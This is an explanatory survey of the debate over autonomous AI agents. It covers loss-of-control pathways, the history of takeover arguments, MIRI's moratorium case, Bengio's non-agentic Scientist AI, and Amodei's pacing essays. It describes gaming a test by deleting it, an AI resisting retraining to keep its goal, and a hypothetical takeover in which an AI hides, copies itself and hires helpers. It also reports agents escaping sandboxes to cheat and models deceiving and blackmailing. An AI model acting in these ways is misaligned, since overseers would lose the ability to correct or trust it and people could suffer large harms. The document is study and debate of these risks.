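# Expert and community disagreement over risks from autonomous AI agents

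## What autonomous agents are and what the dispute is about

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works for minutes or hours, changing files, accounts, orders and sometimes other people's computers. People were debating the risks of such systems long before they existed, and researchers, companies and commentators still disagree about whether agents could escape human control, how quickly their abilities will grow, and what developers and governments should do about it.

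### How an agent works

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an autonomous agent to find and fix the fault that is stopping customers in Canada from checking out. The agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it, having been trained on vast amounts of text. The scaffold is the surrounding software that gives the model tools, memory, a loop that lets it act repeatedly, and sometimes other agents to work with.

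The scaffold first assembles a document containing the programmer's request, a list of tools (search the code, open a file, edit a file, run a command) and the format for requesting each one. The model reads the document and produces a continuation, perhaps a sentence of reasoning followed by a request to search the code for the word "postcode". The model cannot run the search itself, so the scaffold detects the request, runs the search on the shop's computer, adds the result to the end of the document and sends the whole document back. The model then requests to open one of the files. That file holds a rule that accepts only digits, and Canadian postcodes contain letters, so the model requests an edit and the scaffold makes it. The model next requests a run of the shop's automated tests, and nine pass and one fails. The scaffold adds that result to the document too, and the loop continues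 until the model outputs a message that the job is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

The model supplies everything that looks like judgement here: the guess that postcodes are the trouble, the choice of file, and the repair. The scaffold carries out the actions. It also provides the memory, because in a simple agent like this one the model retains nothing between steps except what the document holds. Without the scaffold, the model could only describe the repair. With a weak model, the agent drifts off task or repeats itself, as many users of AutoGPT, a popular scaffold of 2023, discovered.

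A scaffold can also run several agents at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, gives the example of a literature review in which a lead agent splits up the question and hands the parts to subagents. This saves time, but one agent's error can spread to the others, and agents built on the same model may all fail in the same way.

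Definitions of an agent differ over how much human supervision they allow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, includes "little to no human oversight" in its definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires only much less oversight than before. The shop's agent would meet both definitions if it ran overnight, but perhaps only the second if the programmer had to approve every edit. The model is the same in both cases, but the scaffold changes what it can do without asking, which is one reason people disagree about how autonomous the same technology is.

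### Three routes to loss of control, and one thing that is not loss of control

One of the shop's tests was still failing. The model could revise its repair, or it could have the scaffold delete the test so that the remaining tests would all pass. Researchers call the deletion reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. It is a small case of misalignment, a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The programmer notices the deletion and restores the test, and there is no loss of control.

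Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts take seriously outcomes as severe as human extinction. Loss of control could happen in three quite different ways.

**An agent pursues a mistaken goal.** Most of the literature focuses on this route to catastrophe. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training rather than writing its goals line by line, and training can go wrong in at least two ways. First, the score used in training may be a poor measure of what developers want. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Second,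 the system may learn the wrong goal even when the score is suitable. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot instead. To cause a catastrophe, a system with a mistaken goal also needs the ability to evade oversight and keep going when people try to stop it, and it needs the opportunity, which depends on what it is connected to and what it has permission to do.

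A person might deliberately release an agent, in which case the agent may be doing exactly what its owner asked. The owner gives it a goal, some money and a place to run, and makes it hard for anyone, including themselves, to stop it. The motive might be malice, a belief that people should have less control over AI, or emotional attachment to a particular system. Casper and colleagues cite two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as signs that this is close. They write that existing agents in these projects have reached a high degree of goal-directed autonomy and have even earned money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. They also report credible fears among scientists that some systems may soon become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". Being able to earn money is far from being able to survive a determined removal effort, but the example does show that deliberate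 release doesn't require a flaw in training.

**People hand over decisions gradually.** In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control gradually, even if AI abilities never jump suddenly and no AI system plots to take power. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems have always needed people. In the United States consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms produce coffee, for example, because people will buy it with the wages they earn doing work that firms need.

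If AI does the work more cheaply, that link weakens. Wages fall, and consumer demand falls with them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to heed its citizens than one funded by taxes on their labour. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could have trouble stopping this even if they noticed it, because each remedy depends on another system under the same pressure. Voters might use the state to protect jobs, for example, but the companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on shaping policy and public opinion. In the milder version, people stay rich while their share of influence shrinks. In the harsher version, they cannot afford land, energy or food, even though the economy is booming by the usual measures.

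The argument depends heavily on two premises. The first is that AI will become a better substitute for people across nearly all cognitive work, whereas earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move into others. The second is that redistribution will stay within familiar bounds, since Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that unprecedented redistribution would alter the effect on household incomes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies another shared assumption, that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. The remedies also differ. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the product of many agents, with no single culprit or defining event. Better training of any one model would therefore not be enough to prevent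 it, and much of the work of preventing it falls to those who manage AI's entry into society and protect people's livelihoods.

In ordinary misuse, a person stays in control of the agent. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that hackers, very likely working for the Chinese state, had used its AI in attacks on about 30 companies and government agencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the AI carried out 80–90% of the effort and that people stepped in only at critical decisions. The hackers were still in charge, and arresting them or closing their accounts would have ended the operation. Misuse becomes deliberate release once the person responsible can no longer call the agent off, though this may be hard to see from outside.

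Public discussion often divides these risks differently. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*, a 2026 news overview, splits doomsday scenarios into those where self-improving superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) controls people and those where a rogue state or other bad actors use AI. This division leaves out gradual disempowerment. It also causes much confusion when one speaker is thinking of a rogue AI and the other of a criminal using a capable one.

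### Where the argument came from

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from humans. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, gave the first detailed account of how people might fail to prevent this. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the idea that a machine can produce only what its makers have put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat its programmer.

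Wiener's main concern was speed. People may in principle be able to understand any machine, but they may not understand what it is doing until long after it has finished. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner had an off switch but lacked the information to use it in time. If people cannot step in quickly enough, Wiener concluded, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His article anticipated modern arguments about both mistaken goals and human oversight.

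Good (1965) supplied the mechanism for runaway growth that Wiener's article lacks. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But his hopes were conditional on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

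The inference shows that better design is possible, but not how long each round takes. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over that question in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They used "foom" to mean a very rapid climb in ability, which is now more commonly called "takeoff". Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can suddenly dominate most industries, and to consider whether anyone would invest in it. The nearest real case he could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help them build better ones, and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team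 dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community, so no small group gets far ahead.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong precedent. He focused on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. An AI that improves its own design becomes a better designer, while the mouse did not make Engelbart cleverer. He counted the rise of human brains as a takeover that had succeeded, and added that one AI might seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and then hold them against rivals. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more of a cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something gradual, like the Agricultural or Industrial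 Revolutions.

Neither man had a system to test, so their arguments depended heavily on which episode of history each took as the model. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, later made the gradual view measurable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky answered that growth might stay near 5% a year until everyone dies. On that view, economic statistics would give no warning.

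### Who argues now, and what they accept as evidence

The 2008 exchange took place among a few thousand blog readers. By 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who joined the debate after 2008 had their own ideas about what counted as proof.

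Academic machine-learning researchers tend to trust published experiments that others can repeat, and to distrust scenarios that no experiment could refute. Their views vary, however, and two eminent researchers in the field, Bengio and Stuart Russell, sit on the steering committee behind the Singapore agenda. Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, rely on internal tests and on incidents in their own systems. They often know the most, but they also profit from the product, and outsiders have limited information about the models that companies use in-house.

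Writers on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum give much more weight to arguments from first principles, like Good's, and to explicit forecasts. They often state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Korea Times reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at 10%. Such numbers are hard to compare because another person's 10% may have no deadline, may include permanent disempowerment, or may assume that somebody builds superintelligence.

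AI ethics researchers start with documented harm to identifiable people and with who holds power over a system, and many of them see talk of extinction as a distraction from both. Security engineers want a working exploit, a log or a threat model that spells out what an attacker can reach, and they see an agent as one more piece of untrusted software with too many permissions. Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, point to the record of past technologies, to failed predictions of doom, and to the lives and wealth they say would be lost through delay. Many people belong to more than one of these groups.

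The differences matter because the central fear, a catastrophic loss of control over AI, has not happened. Casper and colleagues describe assessing this risk as much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, and in July 2026 they still judged existing AI abilities insufficient to cause a loss of control. Direct evidence of a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it, but acting on argument alone could mean spending heavily against a danger that never existed.

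These groups disagree about how systems are inclined to behave, what they will be able to do, and how people will deploy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists much the same sources of expert disagreement.

- **Will agents act against people?** Some expect capable agents to acquire aims that conflict with human ones. Others see software errors and badly written instructions, even in cases such as the July 2026 break-in at the startup Hugging Face by OpenAI models under test.
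- **How fast will abilities grow?** This is the quarrel between Hanson and Yudkowsky, now with measurements to argue over.
- **Will ordinary safeguards suffice?** Permissions, monitoring, security patches, liability law and off switches have kept other dangerous technologies within bounds. Whether they can do so here depends partly on Wiener's problem of acting in time.

The answers interact. A person who expects misaligned agents but slow progress can reasonably trust ordinary engineering, because early failures should be small enough for people to survive and learn from. Someone who expects fast progress and obedient agents will worry more about who gives the orders. Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit this scheme well, because people could end up with little say over how their economies and governments run even if every agent followed its instructions and every off switch worked.

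## The case against building highly autonomous AI

The strongest opponents of highly autonomous AI agree that nobody should build it, but they disagree about what to allow instead. The moratorium camp wants work toward superintelligence to stop until somebody can show that it is safe. The non-agentic camp would let developers build very powerful AI as long as they don't give it autonomy or goals of its own. Both camps worry about where an AI's goals come from, but the moratorium camp takes this worry further.

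### The argument for a moratorium

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in the 2008 debate, and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is also its conclusion. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, and MIRI's *The Problem* makes much the same case at essay length. The argument has four premises:

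1. Training selects for behaviour and does not fix which goals a system ends up with.
2. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
3. An agent far more capable than people would win a conflict with them.
4. Developers would not get a second attempt.

If all four premises are true, superintelligence built with anything like present methods will probably kill everyone, whoever builds it and whatever they intended. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Reaching 90% requires giving each premise an average probability of about 97%, assuming the ones before it are true. At 80% each, the chance that all four are true is 41%. Even at 50% each, the chance of extinction is 6%, which is a very large risk to run for a commercial product, so critics have to do more than raise doubts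 about the premises.

### Where the goals come from

The claim about training starts from how developers make a model. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that a model begins as billions of random numbers called weights. The model receives an input and produces an output, and an automatic procedure slightly adjusts every weight according to whether it made the right answer more or less likely. After billions of repetitions the outputs are good, but nobody knows how to identify a goal by examining the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the process to growing a plant.

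Their main reason to expect trouble is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, which gave humans a taste for sweetness. For most of human history, sweet food was usually rich in energy. Then people invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Similarly, an AI that developers reward for pleasing people might come to pursue something that accompanied people's approval during training. Nobody would see the difference until the AI had enough power to get that thing without the approval.

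Evolution is an imperfect guide here, because AI developers can inspect their systems, test them in strange situations and start again, none of which happens in natural selection. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection, but thinks the comparison still holds because both find a simple solution that works and then build on it.

A more direct reply is that models learn from human writing and so pick up human motives along with human language. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2026 that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations from this stage of training. Yoshua Bengio agrees but draws the opposite lesson. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), he points out that people wrote those texts while pursuing goals, and that self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are among the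 texts' most common themes. Amodei's point does make the sucralose story less persuasive, because a humanlike motive is at least recognisable, but such a motive may still be unsafe in something that can copy itself thousands of times.

### Why almost any goal might be dangerous

Bostrom (2012) defended two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals.

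In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an essay on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot would move out of the way of a truck if it predicted that being crushed would stop it from delivering coffee, even if it had no fear of death. If its owners wanted to retrain it to fetch tea, a robot that ranked its actions purely by how much coffee they produced would rank resisting above complying, because retraining would mean less coffee. Money, computers and influence also help with most goals, and competitors endanger most of them. The companion essay *Instrumental Convergence* adds that none of this requires malice, since a superintelligence could be as indifferent to people as people are to what lives on the land they clear.

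The argument does not require an AI to have feelings. MIRI calls an AI goal-oriented if it persistently changes the world in ways that bring about a specific long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish does this on the board, capturing pieces because captures help it win.

The argument is strongest when the goal can never be finished, and the website essay does rely on open-ended preferences. A system whose only aim was to file one tax return by Friday would gain something from seizing more computers, because it could check the return again, but so little that a small drawback or risk would outweigh the benefit. It is therefore easy to defend the claim that almost any goal gives a system some reason to seek power, but a takeover requires a decisive reason, and it is much harder to show that almost any goal provides one. Yudkowsky and Soares's best answer is that training will leave a system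 with many odd preferences, only one of which has to be insatiable.

A more common objection is that present models show no such single-mindedness. Amodei argued that the theory tacitly assumes an AI with one coherent, narrow goal, whereas his company's researchers find models to be far more psychologically complex. Yudkowsky replied that the number of goals is irrelevant, because a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples behaves just like one that wants only paperclips, and writers use a single goal to make the mechanics easier to explain. This reply doesn't address Amodei's point about the kind of psychology models have, since people also have many goals and most never try to take over anything.

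MIRI's better answer concerns long tasks. People noticed that ChatGPT didn't seem to pursue goals, and that it was bad at large engineering projects and at writing long series of novels. MIRI thinks these are the same observation. It argues that plans keep running into setbacks, and that a system can finish a long task only if it returns to its goal after each one. As agents get better at long tasks, they should therefore also become harder to divert from their goals.

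That is a testable prediction, and agents have since become much better at long jobs. Some have also broken out of their test environments to cheat on assigned tasks, which Bengio attributes to the combination of imitation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). These incidents fit MIRI's prediction, but breaking rules to complete an assigned task still falls short of pursuing a goal of the agent's own for years. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, one of the main disagreements between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the economist Ege Erdil in their November 2026 debate was how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice".

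### Would people lose, and could they try again?

MIRI asks readers to picture a superintelligence as at least a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times faster than people do. In a week they would do nearly two centuries of thinking. MIRI acknowledges that experiments would slow them down, but argues that engineers who build space probes also cannot test often, and manage by planning carefully and running simulations. In the scenario on the book's website, the AI avoids suspicion while it copies itself to places nobody watches. It hires people for small errands that look harmless, and reveals itself only once it has its own factories and power supply.

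Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence that an AI could acquire money and helpers. A language model with an account on X, @Truth_Terminal, came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after it asked its audience for funds to hire a server. But raising money from willing strangers is much easier than defeating humanity. The chess comparison is also limited, because Stockfish beats everyone when both sides start with the same pieces, while in a real conflict people would start with the power stations, chip factories and armies. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, leaves open whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

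The moratorium camp has replied to two more hopeful ideas. The first is that an AI would profit from trading with people, because even a party that is better at everything gains from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. The second is that several superintelligences would keep each other in check. The website essay replies that a coalition that had already divided up the available resources would not want to let newcomers in, so people would be left out.

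Many AI researchers would accept that all of this is possible but still expect to notice the problem early and fix it. Weak misaligned systems should fail before strong ones, and developers should learn something from each failure. *Lawfare* also raises this point in discussing what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If there were several years of nearly human-level AI, researchers could study real cases of misalignment while they could still control the systems.

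MIRI argues that developers cannot test in advance how an AI will behave once it has an opportunity to seize power. Until then, a friendly system and a patient hostile one would both behave well. MIRI also expects early failures to be clumsy and therefore easy to dismiss. If developers respond by training away whatever bad reasoning they can see, they may only teach the system to hide it.

This reply is open to the charge that Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make in the title of their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists among the main critiques of the book. If good behaviour fits the theory as well as bad behaviour does, it is hard to say what would count against it. The charge is partly right, because good behaviour from a system too weak to fake it convincingly should be some evidence against the theory, and MIRI gives it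 very little weight.

The events of 2026 partly support each side. OpenAI described its models' attack on Hugging Face as a "warning shot", meaning an incident that reveals a danger without causing the full catastrophe. The Indian Express reports that the company then slowed its scaling, paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and tightened controls on its research environments. In this case, people noticed a failure and the developer changed course. But the slowdown was temporary, and the models involved were far from superhuman in general, whereas MIRI's claim is about systems that could stop anyone from correcting them.

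### The treaty

Since the argument applies to every developer, a ban in one country would not be enough. MIRI wants a worldwide halt. As a first step, it wants governments to create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant computer chips, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance on how to shut that work down.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) turned this into a model agreement of more than fifty pages in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their group, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, describes the agreement's two central measures as limits on the scale of AI training and restrictions on certain AI research. People would keep access to today's safe applications. Yudkowsky and Soares published their own annotated draft treaty, which they described as an illustration by people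 who are not policymakers or experts in international law.

A much shorter statement, released in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gathered wider support. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, as did Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Signatories did not need to accept Yudkowsky and Soares's premises, since a person can want the ban because the risk is unknown or because nobody consulted the public.

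David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, goes further than the statement. After Amodei called in 2026 for developers to slow down but not stop, Krueger told *The Indian Express* that regulation would not be enough and that the world needed an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium on frontier AI development". Such a moratorium would stop the companies' current work, whether or not it leads to superintelligence.

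The obvious obstacle to a halt is that neither the United States nor China wants to stop while the other continues. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that if a global treaty will be necessary, the United States should stop antagonising China now. A halt may also not last if it comes before the public sees the danger, a concern reflected in the subtitle Patel gave their debate, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". MIRI thinks waiting is worse, because nobody can identify the point of no return beforehand and the economy depends more on AI every year, which makes it harder to switch off.

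The campaign is deliberately blunt. Astral Codex Ten describes a split between incrementalists, who think moderate language preserves access to government and industry, and MIRI, which thinks the public is tired of hedged statements and will respond to a clear one. Soares has since taken the same message to The American Conservative, whose readers are not the usual audience for AI research.

### An AI that only predicts

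Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, accept most of MIRI's diagnosis but look for a way to keep the benefits of AI. They divide agency into intelligence (the ability to gain and use knowledge), affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). A brilliant person who is completely paralysed, for example, has intelligence and goals but no affordances, and so cannot change the world. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose a danger of loss of control, so removing one should be enough to prevent it. They propose removing goal-directedness and, because agency comes in degrees, also limiting affordances to the single act of giving a probability.

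They call the result a Scientist AI. Its first component, the world model, generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data. Each theory gets a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Short theories that fit the data well get the most weight. The second component, an inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is correct, averaged over all the theories by weight. Nobody can list every theory, so in practice a neural network approximates the average. The network can learn largely from examples that the world model generates, much as AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself under the known rules.

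An ordinary language model learns to continue what people write, including their lies. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence only that somebody wrote it, and would try to infer whether they wrote it because it was true, because they were mistaken, or because they wanted to sell something.

Suppose the online shop's agent asks to delete an old customer database, and a Scientist AI checks the request. It gives 60% weight to the theory that the database is a spare copy, in which case the chance of serious harm is 1%. It gives 40% weight to the theory that the database is the only backup, in which case the chance is 90%. The weighted average is about 37%, so if the shop blocks anything above 1%, the agent cannot proceed. A system that considered only the more likely theory would have reported 1% and allowed the deletion. Bengio and colleagues call a Scientist AI used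 this way a guardrail, and they hope to build an early version by adapting existing models.

An AI that only makes predictions can still influence the world. For example, a published election forecast may change how people vote. If several different forecasts would each come true once published, the system would in effect be choosing the winner. Bengio and colleagues propose that users instead ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. They also propose that the system keep no memory between questions, so that it could not build up a plan over time. A theory containing a hidden agenda would get less weight than the same theory without one, because the agenda makes it longer, and ten extra bits cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024.

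This last argument holds for an exact calculation, but a real system would only approximate one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had so far tried the relevant methods only on narrow problems, with much smaller networks than leading models use.

### How a predictor becomes an agent

Bengio and colleagues themselves raise a simpler worry. A user could ask the Scientist AI what an agent would do next to achieve a goal, have a scaffold carry out the answer, feed the result back in and ask again. This loop is very close to the one that turns an ordinary model into an agent. They propose having a second copy of the Scientist AI refuse dangerous questions and answers, backed by tight security and by law, and they say that technical measures alone will not be enough.

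This concession matters because anyone who obtained an unguarded copy of a superhuman predictor could build a superhuman agent with a short program. Building only non-agentic AI would therefore require international enforcement, much as a moratorium would, though governments may be more willing to sign an agreement that leaves them with powerful AI. If MIRI is right that solving long problems is itself goal-directed behaviour, a predictor good enough to design a ten-year research programme would have to contain something like an agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can model agents without being one, just as a person can predict a thief's next move without wanting to steal.

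Bengio has since tried to make that reply rigorous. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). A team he leads there wrote *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which gives a mathematical safety case. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains that the core of this case is "consequence invariance", meaning that training never rewards the system for what its answers cause in the world. To do serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, which nothing in training encourages. Under the paper's stated conditions, the chance of producing a dangerous predictor is extremely small. When the wider system needs to search or use a tool, separate, auditable code does so behind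 a guardrail. This argues more strongly than the 2025 paper did that agency won't arise by accident, but it does nothing to stop a person who wants an agent and is willing to remove the guardrail.

Many people want agents because they can do work that a predictor can only advise on. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and argue that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems. MIRI likewise expects companies to build goal-directed AI because it is useful. Bengio and colleagues answer that people can use the guardrail on other developers' agents, so buyers need not give up agents entirely, and that nations will find it easier to restrict dangerous systems once they can get many of the same benefits safely. But their design requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks,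 so a nonprofit with $40 million would have to keep pace with the richest companies in the world or persuade them to adopt its methods.

Bengio's public appeals since then suggest that he does not think the research can win this race on its own. In October 2026, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged the researchers he had trained to quit if they put safety first. After Anthropic went public in November, he told CBS News that he wanted companies, governments and laboratory staff to stop developing ever more capable AI. He now asks for something close to a moratorium while he builds the alternative.

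### Five levels of autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents without relying on superintelligence. Its authors wrote as researchers at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into 17 months later. They sort systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides. The examples below apply their scale to the online shop.

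| Level | What the model decides | Example | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Drafts a reply to a customer | People |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | Sends a complaint to refunds or to deliveries | People decide how each step works; the system decides when |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what details | Looks up a particular order | People decide what gets done; the system decides how |
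| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Investigates a missing parcel from start to finish | People decide which functions exist; the system decides the rest |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes and runs its own program to rearrange the warehouse | The system |

Mitchell and colleagues used product descriptions, industry surveys, news articles and research on agents to examine how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency. A more autonomous agent needs less guidance and can help with more tasks, but it also poses greater risks to safety, security and privacy. An inaccurate model with little autonomy gives a wrong answer, but when the agent is highly autonomous, one error leads to the next. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can access and can, for example, block it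 from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code may cause a breach they didn't foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues recall a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing different warning systems. The researchers conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that semi-autonomous systems, over which people retain some control, offer a better tradeoff. Some people argue that human-level AI would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues respond that if anyone builds it, people should still keep some control over it.

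Their evidence consists of reasoned examples, not measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. But their case does not depend on any premise about superhuman goals. It requires only that agents can be unreliable or that criminals can hijack them.

It is difficult to decide which agents count as fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top level. That level includes the agent that repaired the shop's checkout and the coding assistants that programmers use every day. Under the definition, the checkout agent is acceptable while it stays inside a sealed test environment and unacceptable if it finds a way out. The definition is the more sensible rule, but it makes an agent's acceptability depend on how well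 the constraints hold, which developers may learn only after the agent has escaped them.

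## The case for continuing at a slower pace

Supporters of pacing want frontier development to continue, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Like the moratorium camp, they believe a capable, misaligned agent could do enormous damage, but they are more hopeful that developers can prevent it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed case for this view in two essays in 2026. Between January and September of that year, his position moved considerably closer to that of the people he had criticised.

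### Neither doomed nor safe

Amodei's January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, is about what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it might be only one or two years away. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million such geniuses appear somewhere in the world around 2027 and that a national security adviser has to decide how worried to be.

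Some people argue that there is little reason to worry, because developers train AI to do what people ask and nobody expects a robot vacuum cleaner to attack people. Amodei answers that models have already shown obsessions, flattery, deception, blackmail and cheating that their developers did not want. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he compares training to growing something, but he concludes only that developers can't be sure what they will get.

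Amodei is equally critical of people who think catastrophe is inevitable because power helps with almost any goal. He objects that they treat a vague argument about incentives as a proof. More than a decade of working with AI has made him distrust neat theories about what training will produce.

His own worry is messier. A model might learn from science fiction that AIs rebel, decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. None of these has to be likely for his argument to work. He argues that models behave strangely in many ways, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that models are becoming more persistent as they take on longer tasks. This argument is more robust than the one he rejects because it doesn't depend on a premise about what almost any goal implies, but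 it doesn't indicate how large the risk is.

In January he therefore wanted only limited rules. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, but said it should wait for stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

People who put the risk higher disliked the warning in Amodei's essay against "doomerism", which covered both the belief that doom is certain and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, sided with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in objecting to such labels, which he thought dismissed worried people without answering them. A person can reach a high estimate soberly. Amodei's reasoning also has a gap. His reassurance comes from studying models that people can still supervise, yet the same essay predicts that AI may soon build its own successors. If that compresses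 many years of progress into one, findings about today's models may reveal little about those successors.

### What changed by September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) explains why he changed his mind about the pace of AI development. He reports that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

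The other development was the July attack on Hugging Face. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them joined the attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a swarm with the same misalignment and greater ability could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under a single controller) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

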